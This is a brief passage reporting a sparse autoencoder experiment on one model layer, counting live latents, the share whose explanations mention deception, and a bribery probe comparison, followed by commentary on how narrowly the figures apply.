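> We trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on layer 20, using 16 billion tokens of web text, and the loss was still falling when we stopped. On a separate sample of 10 million tokens, 620,000 latents fired at least once. We inspected 500 of these at random, and 10 had explanations that mentioned deception (2%, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.6%). On 40 texts about bribery, none of the five most active latents had an explanation that mentioned bribery, although a linear probe on the same activations could identify such texts.

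The probe result contradicts the original claim about bribery, because the layer contains information that distinguishes these texts. The 2% now applies to the alive latents of one dictionary under one way of explaining them. The number 620,000 would probably change with more training, another seed or a larger test sample.
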